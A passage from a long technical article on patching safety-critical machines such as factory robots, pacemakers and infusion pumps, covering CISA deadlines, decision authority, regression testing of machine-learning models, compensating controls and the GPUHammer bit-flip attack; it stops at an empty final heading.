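Agencies must do the forensic check because a patch generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* explains. The table requires the check for flaws that meet all four criteria and in two other cases, which several summaries omit.

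Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the recommended timetable, which starts when CISA adds the flaw to KEV. Within two hours, staff should determine whether the three-day deadline and forensic check apply. By the end of the first day, they should save any evidence that would be lost when the computer loses power, and only then install critical patches. They should analyse the evidence on the second day and report by the end of the third. On a robot that keeps few logs, restarting the onboard computer to install a patch could destroy the best evidence of tampering.

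### A deadline that ignores injury

The directive draws on SSVC but leaves out SSVC's question about human impact, so none of the directive's four questions is about whether anyone could get hurt. The robot is not publicly exposed, because the factory's firewall blocks the internet. The flaw in its inference server isn't in KEV, and it gives an attacker total control of the server. The deadline for fixing it would be 60 days if attackers could automate the attack and the next upgrade if they couldn't, even though an attack might kill the worker on the platform. The flaw that lets someone raise an infusion pump's maximum dose would get one of the same two deadlines. By contrast, a flaw in a public website that lists canteen menus could require a fix within three days.

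In CISA's defence, the directive protects government networks, and its deadlines are the latest permitted dates, so an agency may fix a dangerous machine sooner. CISA also had a reason to treat machines deep inside a network as less urgent. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) reports that CISA found attackers there rely mostly on valid passwords and poor configurations, and less on flaws in products. This is a reasonable way to set priorities for an office, but it is less reassuring in a factory, where an intruder who got in with a stolen password may need only one flaw to stop the robot from detecting people.

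It is unclear how far the directive covers OT, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. Its introduction refers to protecting "information technology assets", but Nozomi Networks' *How to Meet the OMB M-26-14 and CISA BOD 26-04 Cybersecurity Requirements* interprets the directive as covering industrial and other connected devices that form part of an agency's information system. The decision table has no separate deadlines for such devices, so a controller within scope gets the same deadline as a web server. Nozomi points out, though, that risk in OT depends on physical consequences.

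Claroty calls the approach untenable for organisations that run such equipment, because patching takes so long and manufacturers no longer support some of the machines. Both companies sell security products for OT, but the delays described earlier for robots and pumps support Claroty's objection.

An agency can extend some patching deadlines by taking a machine off the internet. For a flaw that is not in KEV and that attackers can automate to gain total control, the deadline goes from three days to 60. It stays at three days if the flaw is in KEV. Isolation has a similar effect in the timing model, where it lowers the attack rate and lengthens the best delay before patching.

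Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, thinks agencies will struggle to decide what counts as exposed. In a post for his current employer, runZero, he asks whether a machine behind a firewall becomes exposed when someone discovers a flaw that could make the firewall let all traffic through. The question matters as much for a safety case that counts the firewall as a barrier.

### Can anyone patch in three days?

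CISA expects three-day deadlines to be rare. At one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under that deadline and 60% could wait until the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Beardsley expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, is more critical. It calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow. It also objects that the guidance doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them. Agencies that have severe difficulty installing a patch should contact CISA, which is sensible but doesn't settle what to do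 in the hardest cases.

CISA does set very short patching deadlines. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one such order on Tuesday 27 October 2026, while the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. Such a deadline may well be right for a public website. If a pump's manufacturer uses PHP on the server that sends out updates, patching that server quickly is important for the pump's safety, though the pump's own software should still go through its usual tests.

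India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, asks for even faster action. Its guidance of 25 May 2026 gives 12 hours as an "indicative" period for containing or fixing flaws in internet-facing systems that attackers are already using. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws*, makes the guidance sound stricter than it is. The objections to CISA's three days apply even more strongly to 12 hours. With the robot's invented test rate, three days of testing remove 78% of the risk from the patch, but 12 hours remove only 22%. For most machines that can injure people, the realistic way to meet the Indian target is to isolate or stop the machine and patch it later.

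### Deadlines for medical devices and industrial plants

Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, a manufacturer that judges the risk from a flaw to be uncontrolled should tell customers within 30 days of learning of the flaw, give them interim protective measures and plan a fix. Within 60 days of learning of the flaw, it should fix it, validate the change and distribute the update. A manufacturer that meets both deadlines, takes part in an information-sharing organisation and knows of no deaths or serious injuries from the flaw can avoid a formal report to the FDA. If the risk is controlled, the fix can go into a routine update.

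These deadlines apply to the manufacturer, so a hospital may not receive the update until day 60, and then still has to install it. The FDA generally doesn't need to approve a change made only to strengthen security, so waiting for approval is seldom a good reason for delay.

For industrial plants, the technical report IEC TR 62443-2-3 mostly divides the work of patching between the supplier and the plant's owner. The supplier tests whether patches for operating systems and other third-party software work with its product, and tells customers which are compatible. The owner then tests the compatible patches and decides when to install them, based on the risk. Letting the owner decide suits plants with very different hazards, but owners who keep postponing face no outside deadline.

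### The pacemaker update of 2017

In August 2017 Abbott released new firmware for pacemakers it had acquired with St. Jude Medical. The old firmware had flaws that could let someone within radio range change how a pacemaker worked. RAPS's *Abbott recalls 465,000 pacemakers* explains that the update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The update didn't require surgery, but a failed update could leave a patient without a working pacemaker.

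CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* lists the failure rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. The last column shows how many failures there would be at those rates if all 465,000 pacemakers received the update.

| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected cases in 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Loss of programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
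| Loss of diagnostic data | None reported | None |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | About 14 |

The 14 cases show why the decision was difficult. If an attack would be as harmful as a complete loss of function, the update makes sense for a patient whose chance of being attacked over the pacemaker's remaining life is more than 3 in 100,000. Nobody could measure that chance, which might be well above the threshold for a senator and well below it for most patients.

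The harm from a failed update also varied between patients. Someone whose heart depends on the pacemaker for every beat could die in moments, while another patient might only feel unwell. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* therefore left the decision to each physician. The FDA and Abbott advised doctors to discuss the update at the patient's next regular visit and did not recommend replacing the pacemakers as a precaution. Patients who depended on pacing were to have the update where staff had temporary pacing equipment and a spare pacemaker ready.

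Fornell (2017) describes the FDA's other precautions. Staff should save the pacemaker's settings and diagnostic data before the update. Afterwards they should confirm that the pacemaker works, has left backup mode and still has the right settings. These steps address the known malfunctions, and they are possible because a doctor updates one patient's pacemaker at a time. A manufacturer that sends an update to thousands of vehicles overnight has no staff present to check each one.

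HIPAA Journal later reported that the 2017 update had caused no serious malfunctions. It failed to install fully in 0.62% of cases, almost four times the earlier rate of incomplete updates, but technical support quickly resolved these cases. The absence of serious malfunctions is encouraging but doesn't show that the estimate for complete loss of function was too high. Doctors would have to install about 100,000 updates without a complete loss of function before anyone could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.003%.

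Reducing the risk without a patch can have medical drawbacks. When Abbott later released an update for other heart devices, some of them couldn't accept the new software. Switching off their radio would have prevented an attack, but it would also have stopped them sending data to the patient's doctor, and the FDA advised against it.

### Who decides

With the pacemakers, it was clear who decided, but a factory often has no equivalent of the physician. If the advisory about the robot's inference server arrives at six on a Friday evening, the security analyst who reads it may have no authority over production, the night supervisor may not know what an inference server is, and the safety engineer may be away until Monday. In that case, the robot keeps running without anyone having decided that it should.

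Each manager also sees only part of the risk. The security manager takes the blame for a successful attack and will tend to patch early, while the production manager will tend to wait because output is lost whenever the robot stops. The safety engineer may resist any change to software that has passed its tests. If one of them decides alone, the decision is likely to depend more on that person's job than on the danger to the worker on the platform.

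Whoever is on shift, including the security analyst, should have the authority to stop or isolate the robot without a manager's permission, because a late stop could kill someone while a needless one loses a few hours of production. The robot should restart only after the person responsible for the safety case agrees. For a ventilator or a chemical reactor, where stopping can do harm, the person on shift needs a procedure written in advance or a clinician or process engineer on call.

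The safety engineer and the security manager should approve a patch together, once the manufacturer has confirmed that it supports the new version. The production manager can then choose when to install it, up to a deadline set by the other two. Someone at the manufacturer also needs to be able to approve an emergency patch at a weekend, so the purchase contract should specify how to reach them.

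Deferring a patch leaves people exposed to a known flaw, so a senior manager who is responsible for injuries as well as output must sign the deferral. That manager should see written advice from both the safety and the security staff, including any disagreement between them. The deferral should end automatically if the flaw is added to the KEV catalogue, a working exploit appears, or someone changes the firewall rule the decision depends on.

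The owner has to settle all this before an advisory arrives. CISA's guidance gives agencies two hours to make the first decision about the most urgent flaws, and attackers with AI tools have gained privileged access to a network in under three hours. According to Inside Privacy, the directive requires agencies to define roles and responsibilities clearly in their policies. A factory could do the same on one page that also names a deputy for each role and records a few decisions made in advance, such as isolating any robot within an hour if attackers are using a flaw that could disable one of its barriers. Staff could then test the plan one Friday evening by phoning the people it lists to see who answers.

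## How is a patch shown to leave the system safe?

After the people responsible agree to install a patch, they have to show that it will leave the machine as safe as it was before. The patch for the factory robot's inference server would fix the flaw that lets an attacker hide people from the motion planner, but the safety case relies on tests of the old version.

Safety and security engineers tend to see such changes differently. Mugarza, Yarza and colleagues explain in *Safety and Security Concept for Software Updates on Mixed-criticality Systems* that confidence in a system's safety grows with its hours in service, because trouble-free running is evidence that the design has no hidden faults. Confidence in its security falls over time as people disclose new flaws. Security standards therefore require regular updates, while safety standards such as IEC 61508 discourage avoidable changes,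 which can lead to expensive recertification. For the robot, years of safe running with the old inference server are only weak evidence that the new one is safe.

### From the signed file to the first robot

Staff first check that the patch is authentic. A valid digital signature shows that the file came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it since, but it is no evidence that the software works.

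An engineer then finds out what the patch changes, which is often more than the flaw. A new version of an inference server may bring newer libraries and different default settings. Comparing the old and new SBOMs shows which components changed, but the owner depends on the manufacturer for the details. Suppliers can lack information too. Oberti, Abrate and colleagues (2024) note in *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* that a vehicle's complete architecture often stays undisclosed, which makes it hard to judge how serious a vulnerability is. This must also make it hard to judge what a fix could disturb.

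Change-impact analysis traces each change to the safety requirements it could affect. For the robot, the result might look like this:

| Change in the patch | Requirement at risk | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New handling of network requests | The planner receives the model's real output | Repeat the attack and confirm that it fails |
| Newer numerical library | The model detects people above the scanning plane | Run both versions on the same images |
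| Newer graphics driver | Results arrive in time for the robot to stop | Measure response times on a hot, fully loaded robot |
| Server now restarts itself after an error | The robot stops if camera results stop | Halt the server while the robot is moving |

Most of these are regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. The analysis may miss a connection, so a short, fixed set of tests should also follow every patch. On this robot, the set would include tests of the emergency stop and the scanner's stop.

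The tests need a robot with the same computer, camera and power settings as those on the factory floor, running its usual software. Matching these conditions matters most for timing. Suppose the old version took 0.08 seconds to process an image on average and never more than 0.12. The new one averages 0.06, but takes 0.4 seconds for one image in 10,000. At ten images a second, that happens about every 17 minutes, and at full speed the robot travels an extra 42 centimetres before it can react. The average has improved, so only a test that records the slowest responses would reveal the problem.

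A factory with 40 robots could then update one and run it for a day in an aisle without platforms, then update five and run them for a week, then update the rest. Meanwhile, staff should watch for slow responses, unexpected stops, and cases where the scanner detects someone's legs but the camera reports nobody. They should decide beforehand how many of these events would halt the rollout.

Some faults leave no time for a person to intervene. Mugarza and colleagues describe an update cycle for vehicles in which monitoring software checks timing and other safety limits before, during and after an update. The software has to react within the process safety time, the interval between a fault and the accident it would cause. It runs on the vehicle because sending data to a remote server would take too long. Their design assumes that the vehicle can always reach a safe state, such as stopping.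 A ventilator has no such safe state, so it would need a second device ready to take over.

Staff also need a tested way to restore the old version, one that works even if the power fails halfway through the update. Rolling back a security patch reopens the flaw, so staff must restore the isolation or other compensating control at the same time. Some machines block older software to stop attackers from reinstalling a vulnerable version. The manufacturer of such a machine has to prepare a specially signed rollback version before the rollout starts.

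### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a genuine update for Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. The update left more than 8 million Windows systems repeatedly crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

The update contained only new patterns for recognising attacks, not new program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February. A definition file listed 21 pieces of information that a pattern could examine, but the program supplied only 20. All earlier patterns of this type, including those in the tests, accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never read that position. One of the July patterns required a particular value there, so the program tried to read past the end of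 the list. Because Falcon runs partly in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer.

An automated validator had approved the patterns, but it relied on the same false assumption that the program would supply 21 values. Microsoft's certification didn't catch the fault either, because it covers each release of the program together with the pattern files that exist at the time, and this file came later.

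CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of values, both when it builds the program and while the program runs. Its tests now require a specific value in every position. It sends new patterns to a small group of computers first and waits before sending them to each larger group. Customers can choose where and when to receive them.

Staged release is probably the most useful of these controls, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the next fault. Computers crashed soon after they received the July file, so releasing it to a few hundred first would have exposed the problem. Staged release works less well for a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as a robot failing to recognise someone in a reflective jacket at dusk.

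When the robot's owner changes a settings file, the change needs the same tests as new code, even if the file looks like harmless data. For example, the owner might raise the confidence the model needs to report a person from 0.5 to 0.7. This changes a single number, but the robot might then ignore someone half hidden behind a pallet.

### Different answers from an unchanged model

A new driver, library or compiler can change a model's output even if the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stay the same. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008 and rounds it to 1010.

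Compilers translate a model into instructions for a particular processor. They rearrange and merge steps to save time, so a compiled model can give different results from the original even though the two are mathematically equivalent, as *ProCerDCL* (2026) explains. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a decision when two answers are almost tied.

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, measured how often this happens. He ran four image classifiers on 7,854 photographs, changed the software around the classifiers, and counted the images for which a classifier's top prediction changed.

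| Change | Image decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Newer version of the PyTorch library | None |
| Conversion at full precision, four tools | None |
| Conversion with TensorRT's default settings | Up to 0.11% |
| Conversion to 8-bit numbers, ResNet 50 model, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% |
| Conversion to 8-bit numbers, EfficientNet model, TensorRT | 98.13% |

The last conversion ruined the model, which any accuracy test would reveal. The 4.07% of answers that changed are harder to notice because accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. Of the roughly 320 images affected, 102 went from wrong to right, 114 went from right to wrong, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another.

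Converting a model to 8-bit numbers saves memory and time, but the converter needs sample images to choose its scales. When Rane repeated the ONNX Runtime conversion with different samples, the two versions disagreed on 3.44% of images. A manufacturer that rebuilds a model for a patch may therefore ship a slightly different one. Comparing the converted file's hash between builds, as well as the original file's, would reveal this.

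His remedy uses only 200 training images. Before any conversion, he picked those on which the original model's two leading answers were closest. He then flagged any converted model that changed its answer on at least one of them. This caught all 40 set-ups that changed at least 0.5% of image decisions, with no false alarms among the exact full-precision conversions. The same check with 200 random images caught 95% of the 40 set-ups.

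The robot's engineers could use the same method, but they should add images of the hazards themselves, since Rane tested everyday objects and dog breeds. Near ties expose changes in arithmetic, but they may not include a crane load that the model confidently overlooks. The engineers should also repeat the experiment on the robot's own processor, because Rane ran the software meant for phones on an ordinary computer processor.

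Language models can vary much more, because one changed word affects everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the less precise number formats common in these models produce larger rounding errors. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests of one such format in 12 set-ups with different types and numbers of graphics processors and different numbers of requests handled together. Accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9%, and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens (pieces of words). An engineer testing a patch to such a system needs to measure how much the old version's results vary, or ordinary variation will look like damage from the patch.

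### Better on average, worse on some cases

A retrained model has new weights, and it may fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call these negative flips. They measure them in two ways:

share of all cases = cases that went from right to wrong ÷ all test cases

share of formerly right cases = cases that went from right to wrong ÷ cases the old model got right

Suppose the robot's old model finds the person in 900 of 1,000 test images and the new one in 930. The new model finds the person in 60 images where the old one failed, but misses the person in 30 where the old one succeeded. Those 30 images give a negative flip rate of 3.0% of all images, or 3.3% of the old model's 900 successes. If most of the 30 show someone leaning out from a platform, the robot has become more dangerous even though it now detects more people.

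Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) use the first measure in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. They replaced an image classifier that recognised 500 kinds of object with a larger one that recognised 1,000. On the original 500, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of cases went from right to wrong. Their training method, which penalises the new model for departing from the old one's correct answers, reduced this to 3.49%, which is still about one new error in every 29 cases.

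The choice of measure can change how large a regression looks. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measure regressions as a share of the answers the old model got right. In one language model update, accuracy on 3,000 exam questions rose by 8.2 percentage points, yet the new model got 27.4% of the old model's correct answers wrong. That is about 9% of all the questions.

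The researchers also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify negative flips in advance. No sign worked for every task and update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This raised overall accuracy in one trial, left it unchanged in another and slightly lowered it in the third. An operator therefore can't count on catching negative flips while the system is running and has to look for them before release.

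For machines that move, the type of test also matters. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained two driving planners, which choose a vehicle's path, on new types of traffic scene. They ran an open-loop test, which compares the planned path with what a human driver did, and a closed-loop test, in which the planner drives in a simulator and its small errors can add up. One planner improved on the open-loop test in 6 of 12 runs but did worse than the original on the closed-loop test in all 12.

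In one run, that planner failed 19 of the 32 scenarios it had previously passed and passed only 4 that it had previously failed. The other planner failed 28 of the 48 it had previously passed under one retraining method, but only 1 when Li and colleagues mixed stored examples from earlier scenes into the training. Their procedure makes forgetting more likely because it trains the planner on one group of scenes after another. Training on all the groups together recovered much of the loss. But no method in the main experiment measurably improved on the original in closed-loop driving.

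An updated model can also disrupt the software that uses its output. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) considers a self-driving system in which only the perception model is replaced. It compares retraining the later stages from scratch, adjusting them from their previous state, and inserting a small layer that converts the new model's output into the form they expect. Whichever method is used, the tests have to cover the whole system, from camera input to vehicle control.

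For the robot, engineers should count negative flips separately for each hazard, because a newly missed person matters more than a newly missed pallet. They also need many images, because even if the new model detects all 3,000 people that the old one detected, the true rate of new misses could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

### When a change needs fresh approval

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for cars, goods vehicles, trailers and some farm machinery. Authorities audit the manufacturer's system for managing updates, which must include secure delivery and checks that the software is intact. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything the authority approved, such as braking or steering. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval before release. Otherwise, the manufacturer records the assessment and releases the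 update.

A fix for the browser in a car's entertainment system would normally need no new approval. But a new library used by the emergency-braking model might need it, even if the supplier calls it a security patch, because it could change when the car brakes. In the EU, the regulation has applied since July 2026 to new complete vehicles if the manufacturer uses software to change their approved characteristics after registration, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The agency, which approves vehicles in Britain, names ISO 24089 as the closest engineering standard. It describes how to plan, test and distribute updates, but following it doesn't replace approval.

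In the United States, a manufacturer can release a security-only patch without a new FDA submission only if it has first checked that the patch has no other effect on the device and documented the result. If a patch for an infusion pump also changes how the pump calculates a dose, this exemption doesn't apply, and the manufacturer has to assess whether the change needs a submission. A change that needs one must meet the FDA's current expectations, and in February 2026 the agency replaced cybersecurity guidance that was only about eight months old.

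Retraining a model usually changes more than security, so AI devices have another route, called a predetermined change control plan. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a plan for software that finds bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds at least 95% of bleeds.

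Setting the pass mark in advance stops a manufacturer from lowering it after a disappointing test. But a patched model could meet the 95% mark while missing small bleeds that the earlier version found, so a good plan would also limit negative flips. An urgent patch may require a change that nobody foresaw when writing the plan.

### Patching a machine that cannot stop

Some machines can't shut down for an update. Mugarza Inchausti (2019), in *Quarantine-mode based Live Patching for Zero Downtime Safety-critical Systems*, proposed Cetratus, a framework for replacing parts of a program while it runs. One person, the updater, starts the change, and a second, the auditor, has to approve it. The system verifies that the patch is genuine, then runs the new version in quarantine, a separate partition meant to keep its faults from spreading. The new version leaves quarantine only after monitoring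 shows it is trustworthy enough.

The thesis applies Cetratus to a building's energy management system, where the patch encrypts customers' data, and to the radio link between trains and trackside equipment, where the patch replaces a weak method of authenticating messages. These are realistic security patches, but neither involves a learned model, whose faults may be harder to notice than a crash or a late response.

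If the robot's new inference server misses one person in 10,000, quarantine would have to last about 30,000 encounters with people to have a 95% chance of revealing even one miss. That would take 60 days if the robot meets 500 people a day. During that time, either the old version would stay in control and leave the flaw open, or the new one would take over and expose people to undiscovered faults. Quarantine therefore can't replace laboratory tests that deliberately include rare cases. The robot can park for its update, so Cetratus would be more useful on a machine that can't easily stop, such as a signalling computer.

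### What automated gates can miss

An automated release gate blocks a new version that fails preset tests. In an experiment with text classifiers, *Alteron* (2026) checked whether harmless edits, such as extra spaces, changed a model's answers. One update raised accuracy from 46% to 73% and would have passed a gate that tested only accuracy, but this gate blocked it because the pass rate on the extra-spaces test fell from 69% to 45%.

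In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, an AAAI-26 paper, Zhao proposes generating much of the safety case in the same way. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record of the property tested, the measure, the value and the conditions, with a hash that ties it to one exact file. When a component changes, the system finds every record that depends on it, updates those records and compares them with a safety policy. The conditions are particularly useful for patches because they show immediately when a library update has made evidence out of date, as when a result is valid only for a certain version of PyTorch.

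The paper's only demonstration is an illustrative chatbot, and its numbers show a weakness. An update adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate to 8,000 that are 95% accurate. The system calculates a weighted average of 92% instead of testing the combined collection. The average is correct, but the new documents contain half of all the errors while making up only a fifth of the collection. Someone who asks only about new topics could get a wrong answer one time in five. For the robot, the same averaging could hide poor detection at one new workstation behind good results everywhere else.

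Another of Zhao's rules has a similar problem. If two models that work together pass a robustness test 80% and 60% of the time, the rule gives the pair the lower figure, 60%, as a conservative estimate. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, the true figure is 40%.

The framework also rolls back to the previous version automatically when errors in service exceed a limit. That makes sense for a chatbot, but after a security patch the rollback would reinstall the vulnerable software, and an attacker who could provoke enough errors might trigger it. The gate for a robot should isolate or stop the machine before restoring anything.

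To save time, the system rechecks only the parts that depend on a change, so it will miss any dependency that nobody recorded. If no record links the graphics driver to the robot's stopping distance, a driver update passes without a timing test. CrowdStrike's validator had a related failure because it checked the patterns against a wrong description of the program. Zhao accepts that some questions need judgement and suggests requiring an expert's signed approval. For the robot, this expert should ask which hazards the tests leave out, since the gate has already checked the numbers.

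### Recording the change in the safety case

The safety case should let a later reader see why the engineers considered the patched machine safe. With invented test results, the robot's entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Old and new versions of the inference server, libraries and driver, with hashes |
| Reason | Flaw that let an attacker hide people from the planner |
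| Claims affected | The planner receives the model's real output; the camera detects people above the scanning plane; results arrive in time |
| Evidence | The attack now fails; no person lost in 6,000 images; slowest response 0.11 seconds in 50 hours |
| Conditions | Same edge computer and camera, top speed 1.5 metres per second |
| Remaining doubt | Few images of people carrying large panels |
| Approval | Names of the safety engineer and security manager, with the date |
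| Way back | Old version allowed only while the robot is isolated |

The engineers should act on the doubt about large panels, for example by collecting more images by a set date or keeping the robot out of the area where people carry the panels. They should keep the old test results but mark them as applying only to the old version.

They can then close the defeater card they opened when the advisory arrived, but only for the robots that have received the patch. If 35 of the 40 have the new version and five are waiting for a technician, the claim about the camera holds for the 35, and the other five stay isolated. If anyone later reinstalls the old version on a robot, its card has to be reopened before the robot runs near people again.

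## What if there is no patch?

An owner may have no usable patch for any of four reasons. The vendor may still be writing one, or may have stopped supporting the product. Installing the patch may require a shutdown that would do more harm than the flaw. Or the weakness may lie in what the model has learned, which no corrected file can remove.

When a flaw is in ordinary software, the same compensating controls are available whatever the reason it is unpatched, but how long they are needed varies. If the vendor is working on a fix, the owner needs them until it arrives and should press for a date. If the fix has to wait for a shutdown, attackers can study the published patch in the meantime. An unsupported product needs the controls until it is replaced. If a newer product shares its code, attackers may learn where to look from the newer product's patch.

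### What each control does and what it can break

Taking a machine off the internet shuts out everyone who isn't already on the local network. It can also cut off the manufacturer's remote support and updates. If technicians then bring updates on a USB stick, attackers can use the stick to reach the machine.

Segmentation divides a network into zones separated by firewalls that allow only listed connections. Even if only the fleet server may connect to the robot, an attacker who takes over that server can still reach the robot. The usual side effect of segmentation is that the firewall blocks a needed connection that someone forgot to list. For example, if the new rules block the factory's time server, the robot's clock drifts, and weeks later the robot may reject a valid security certificate.

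A traffic filter examines messages and blocks those that look like the attack. This suits a connection that has to stay open, but an attacker may be able to rewrite the message to evade the filter, and the filter can't inspect encrypted traffic without the keys. It may also block a rare but legitimate message, such as a ventilator alarm, so stop commands and alarms need a path around it.

Disabling the vulnerable feature is often the strongest control because attackers can no longer call it. But other equipment may depend on the feature. For example, the fleet server uses it to check that the robot's model is running. Without that check, nobody would notice a stopped model unless the robot itself halted.

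Reducing speed doesn't prevent an attack, but it limits the harm. At full speed, the robot can't stop within the scanner's 0.4-metre docking field, which an attacker might select. At 0.5 metres per second, its stopping distance is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23 metres

and even the docking field is long enough. The robot could still hit the worker leaning out above the scanning plane, but with a ninth of the energy. The motor controller has to enforce the limit, because an attacker on the edge computer could raise any limit set there. The robot would also deliver fewer parts, and staff might start carrying heavy ones by hand.

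Reducing the software's authority has a similar effect on a drug pump. The software can suggest a dose, but the pump delivers it only after a nurse confirms it. After a hundred correct suggestions, the nurse may confirm the next one without reading it.

Manual operation replaces the software with people, who may be tired or out of practice, and so brings its own risks. If a hospital stops programming its pumps automatically, nurses have more chances to type 50 instead of 5. A factory that parks its robots may use more forklifts, which also injure people. The owner should compare the risk of an attack with the risk of the manual work.

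### Exposed or mitigated

An unpatched machine is exposed if an attacker could still use the flaw to cause the harm the assessor identified. It is mitigated if a control blocks the attack or the harm, and someone has tested that control on that machine. A tracking list that offers only "open" and "closed" can't show the difference. If staff mark a mitigated flaw as closed, they probably won't recheck it when someone changes the firewall that blocks the attack.

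The test has to show that the attack fails and that the machine's safety functions still work. Staff should try real attack code only on a spare machine. On the other machines, they can check that the connection fails. They need to check each one, because any robot plugged into the wrong socket remains exposed.

| Control | Test | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Scan the factory's public addresses from outside | Someone restores remote support |
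| Segmentation | Try to connect from the office, the guest wireless network and a contractor's socket | A new firewall rule, or a flaw in the firewall |
| Filtering | Send the attack and several variants to a spare robot | A variant that gets through |
| Feature disabled | Restart the robot and call the feature | An update or reset that turns it back on |
| Lower speed | Order a higher speed from the edge computer | A heavier load or worn brakes |
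| Manual operation | Have staff work a full shift by hand | Trained staff leave or lose practice |

Each control also needs an expiry date, on which someone repeats the test or takes the machine out of use. In the timing model, isolation lengthens the best delay before patching, but only while the isolation works. If the machine is unsupported, staff should tie the control's expiry date to the machine's replacement budget, because they may otherwise keep renewing a six-month measure for ten years.

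### Errors in a graphics processor's memory

Memory chips store each bit as a tiny charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In an attack known as Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows so rapidly that cells in nearby rows lose charge and their bits flip. The cause is in the chip, so a software update can't remove it.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. They found only eight bits they could flip, but flipping one was enough to ruin an image classifier. The classifiers stored each weight as a 16-bit number, and the damaging flips changed the top bit of the exponent. This multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The table gives the share of images for which each classifier's first answer was right.

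| Classifier | Before | After one flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per classifier, each with the flipped bit in a different weight. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy. Two other flips landed in a less important part of the number and had almost no effect. The attacker also had to run programs on the same graphics processor as the victim, with error correction off.

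An attacker who gained access to the factory robot's inference server would have easier ways to falsify its results than flipping bits. Rowhammer is a greater concern on a central server where several customers or departments share a graphics processor.

In July 2025, NVIDIA advised switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single wrong bit in a small block of data. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice also covered Jetson, NVIDIA's small computers for robots and similar machines. Lin and colleagues reported that ECC on the A6000 took up 6.5% of the memory and up to 12% of the memory bandwidth, and made machine-learning programs run 3% to 10% slower.

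### What the slowdown means for braking

A 10% slowdown matters little for a machine with time to spare. If the robot's slowest response rises from 0.12 to 0.132 seconds, the robot travels another 1.8 centimetres before it reacts. Lowering its top speed from 1.50 to 1.48 metres per second more than makes up for that. With the same added delay, a car at 30 metres per second would travel another 36 centimetres.

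The slowdown matters more on a computer that is already close to its limit. Suppose an image arrives every 100 milliseconds and takes 95 milliseconds to process. Error correction raises the processing time to 104.5 milliseconds, so the computer falls 4.5 milliseconds further behind with each image. After ten seconds, the robot is steering by an image 0.45 seconds out of date, and it travels 68 centimetres in that time. Software that discards waiting images avoids the growing delay, but the robot then looks at the aisle less often. The lost memory could also matter if the model only just fits.

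An owner should therefore measure the slowest responses on the actual machine with error correction on. If they miss the deadline, the owner can accept a lower speed, use a smaller model that engineers would have to test from scratch, or use a faster computer. Leaving error correction off might be reasonable on a robot that runs only its owner's software, but the safety case would then depend on nobody else getting code onto the robot.

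### A mitigation that expired

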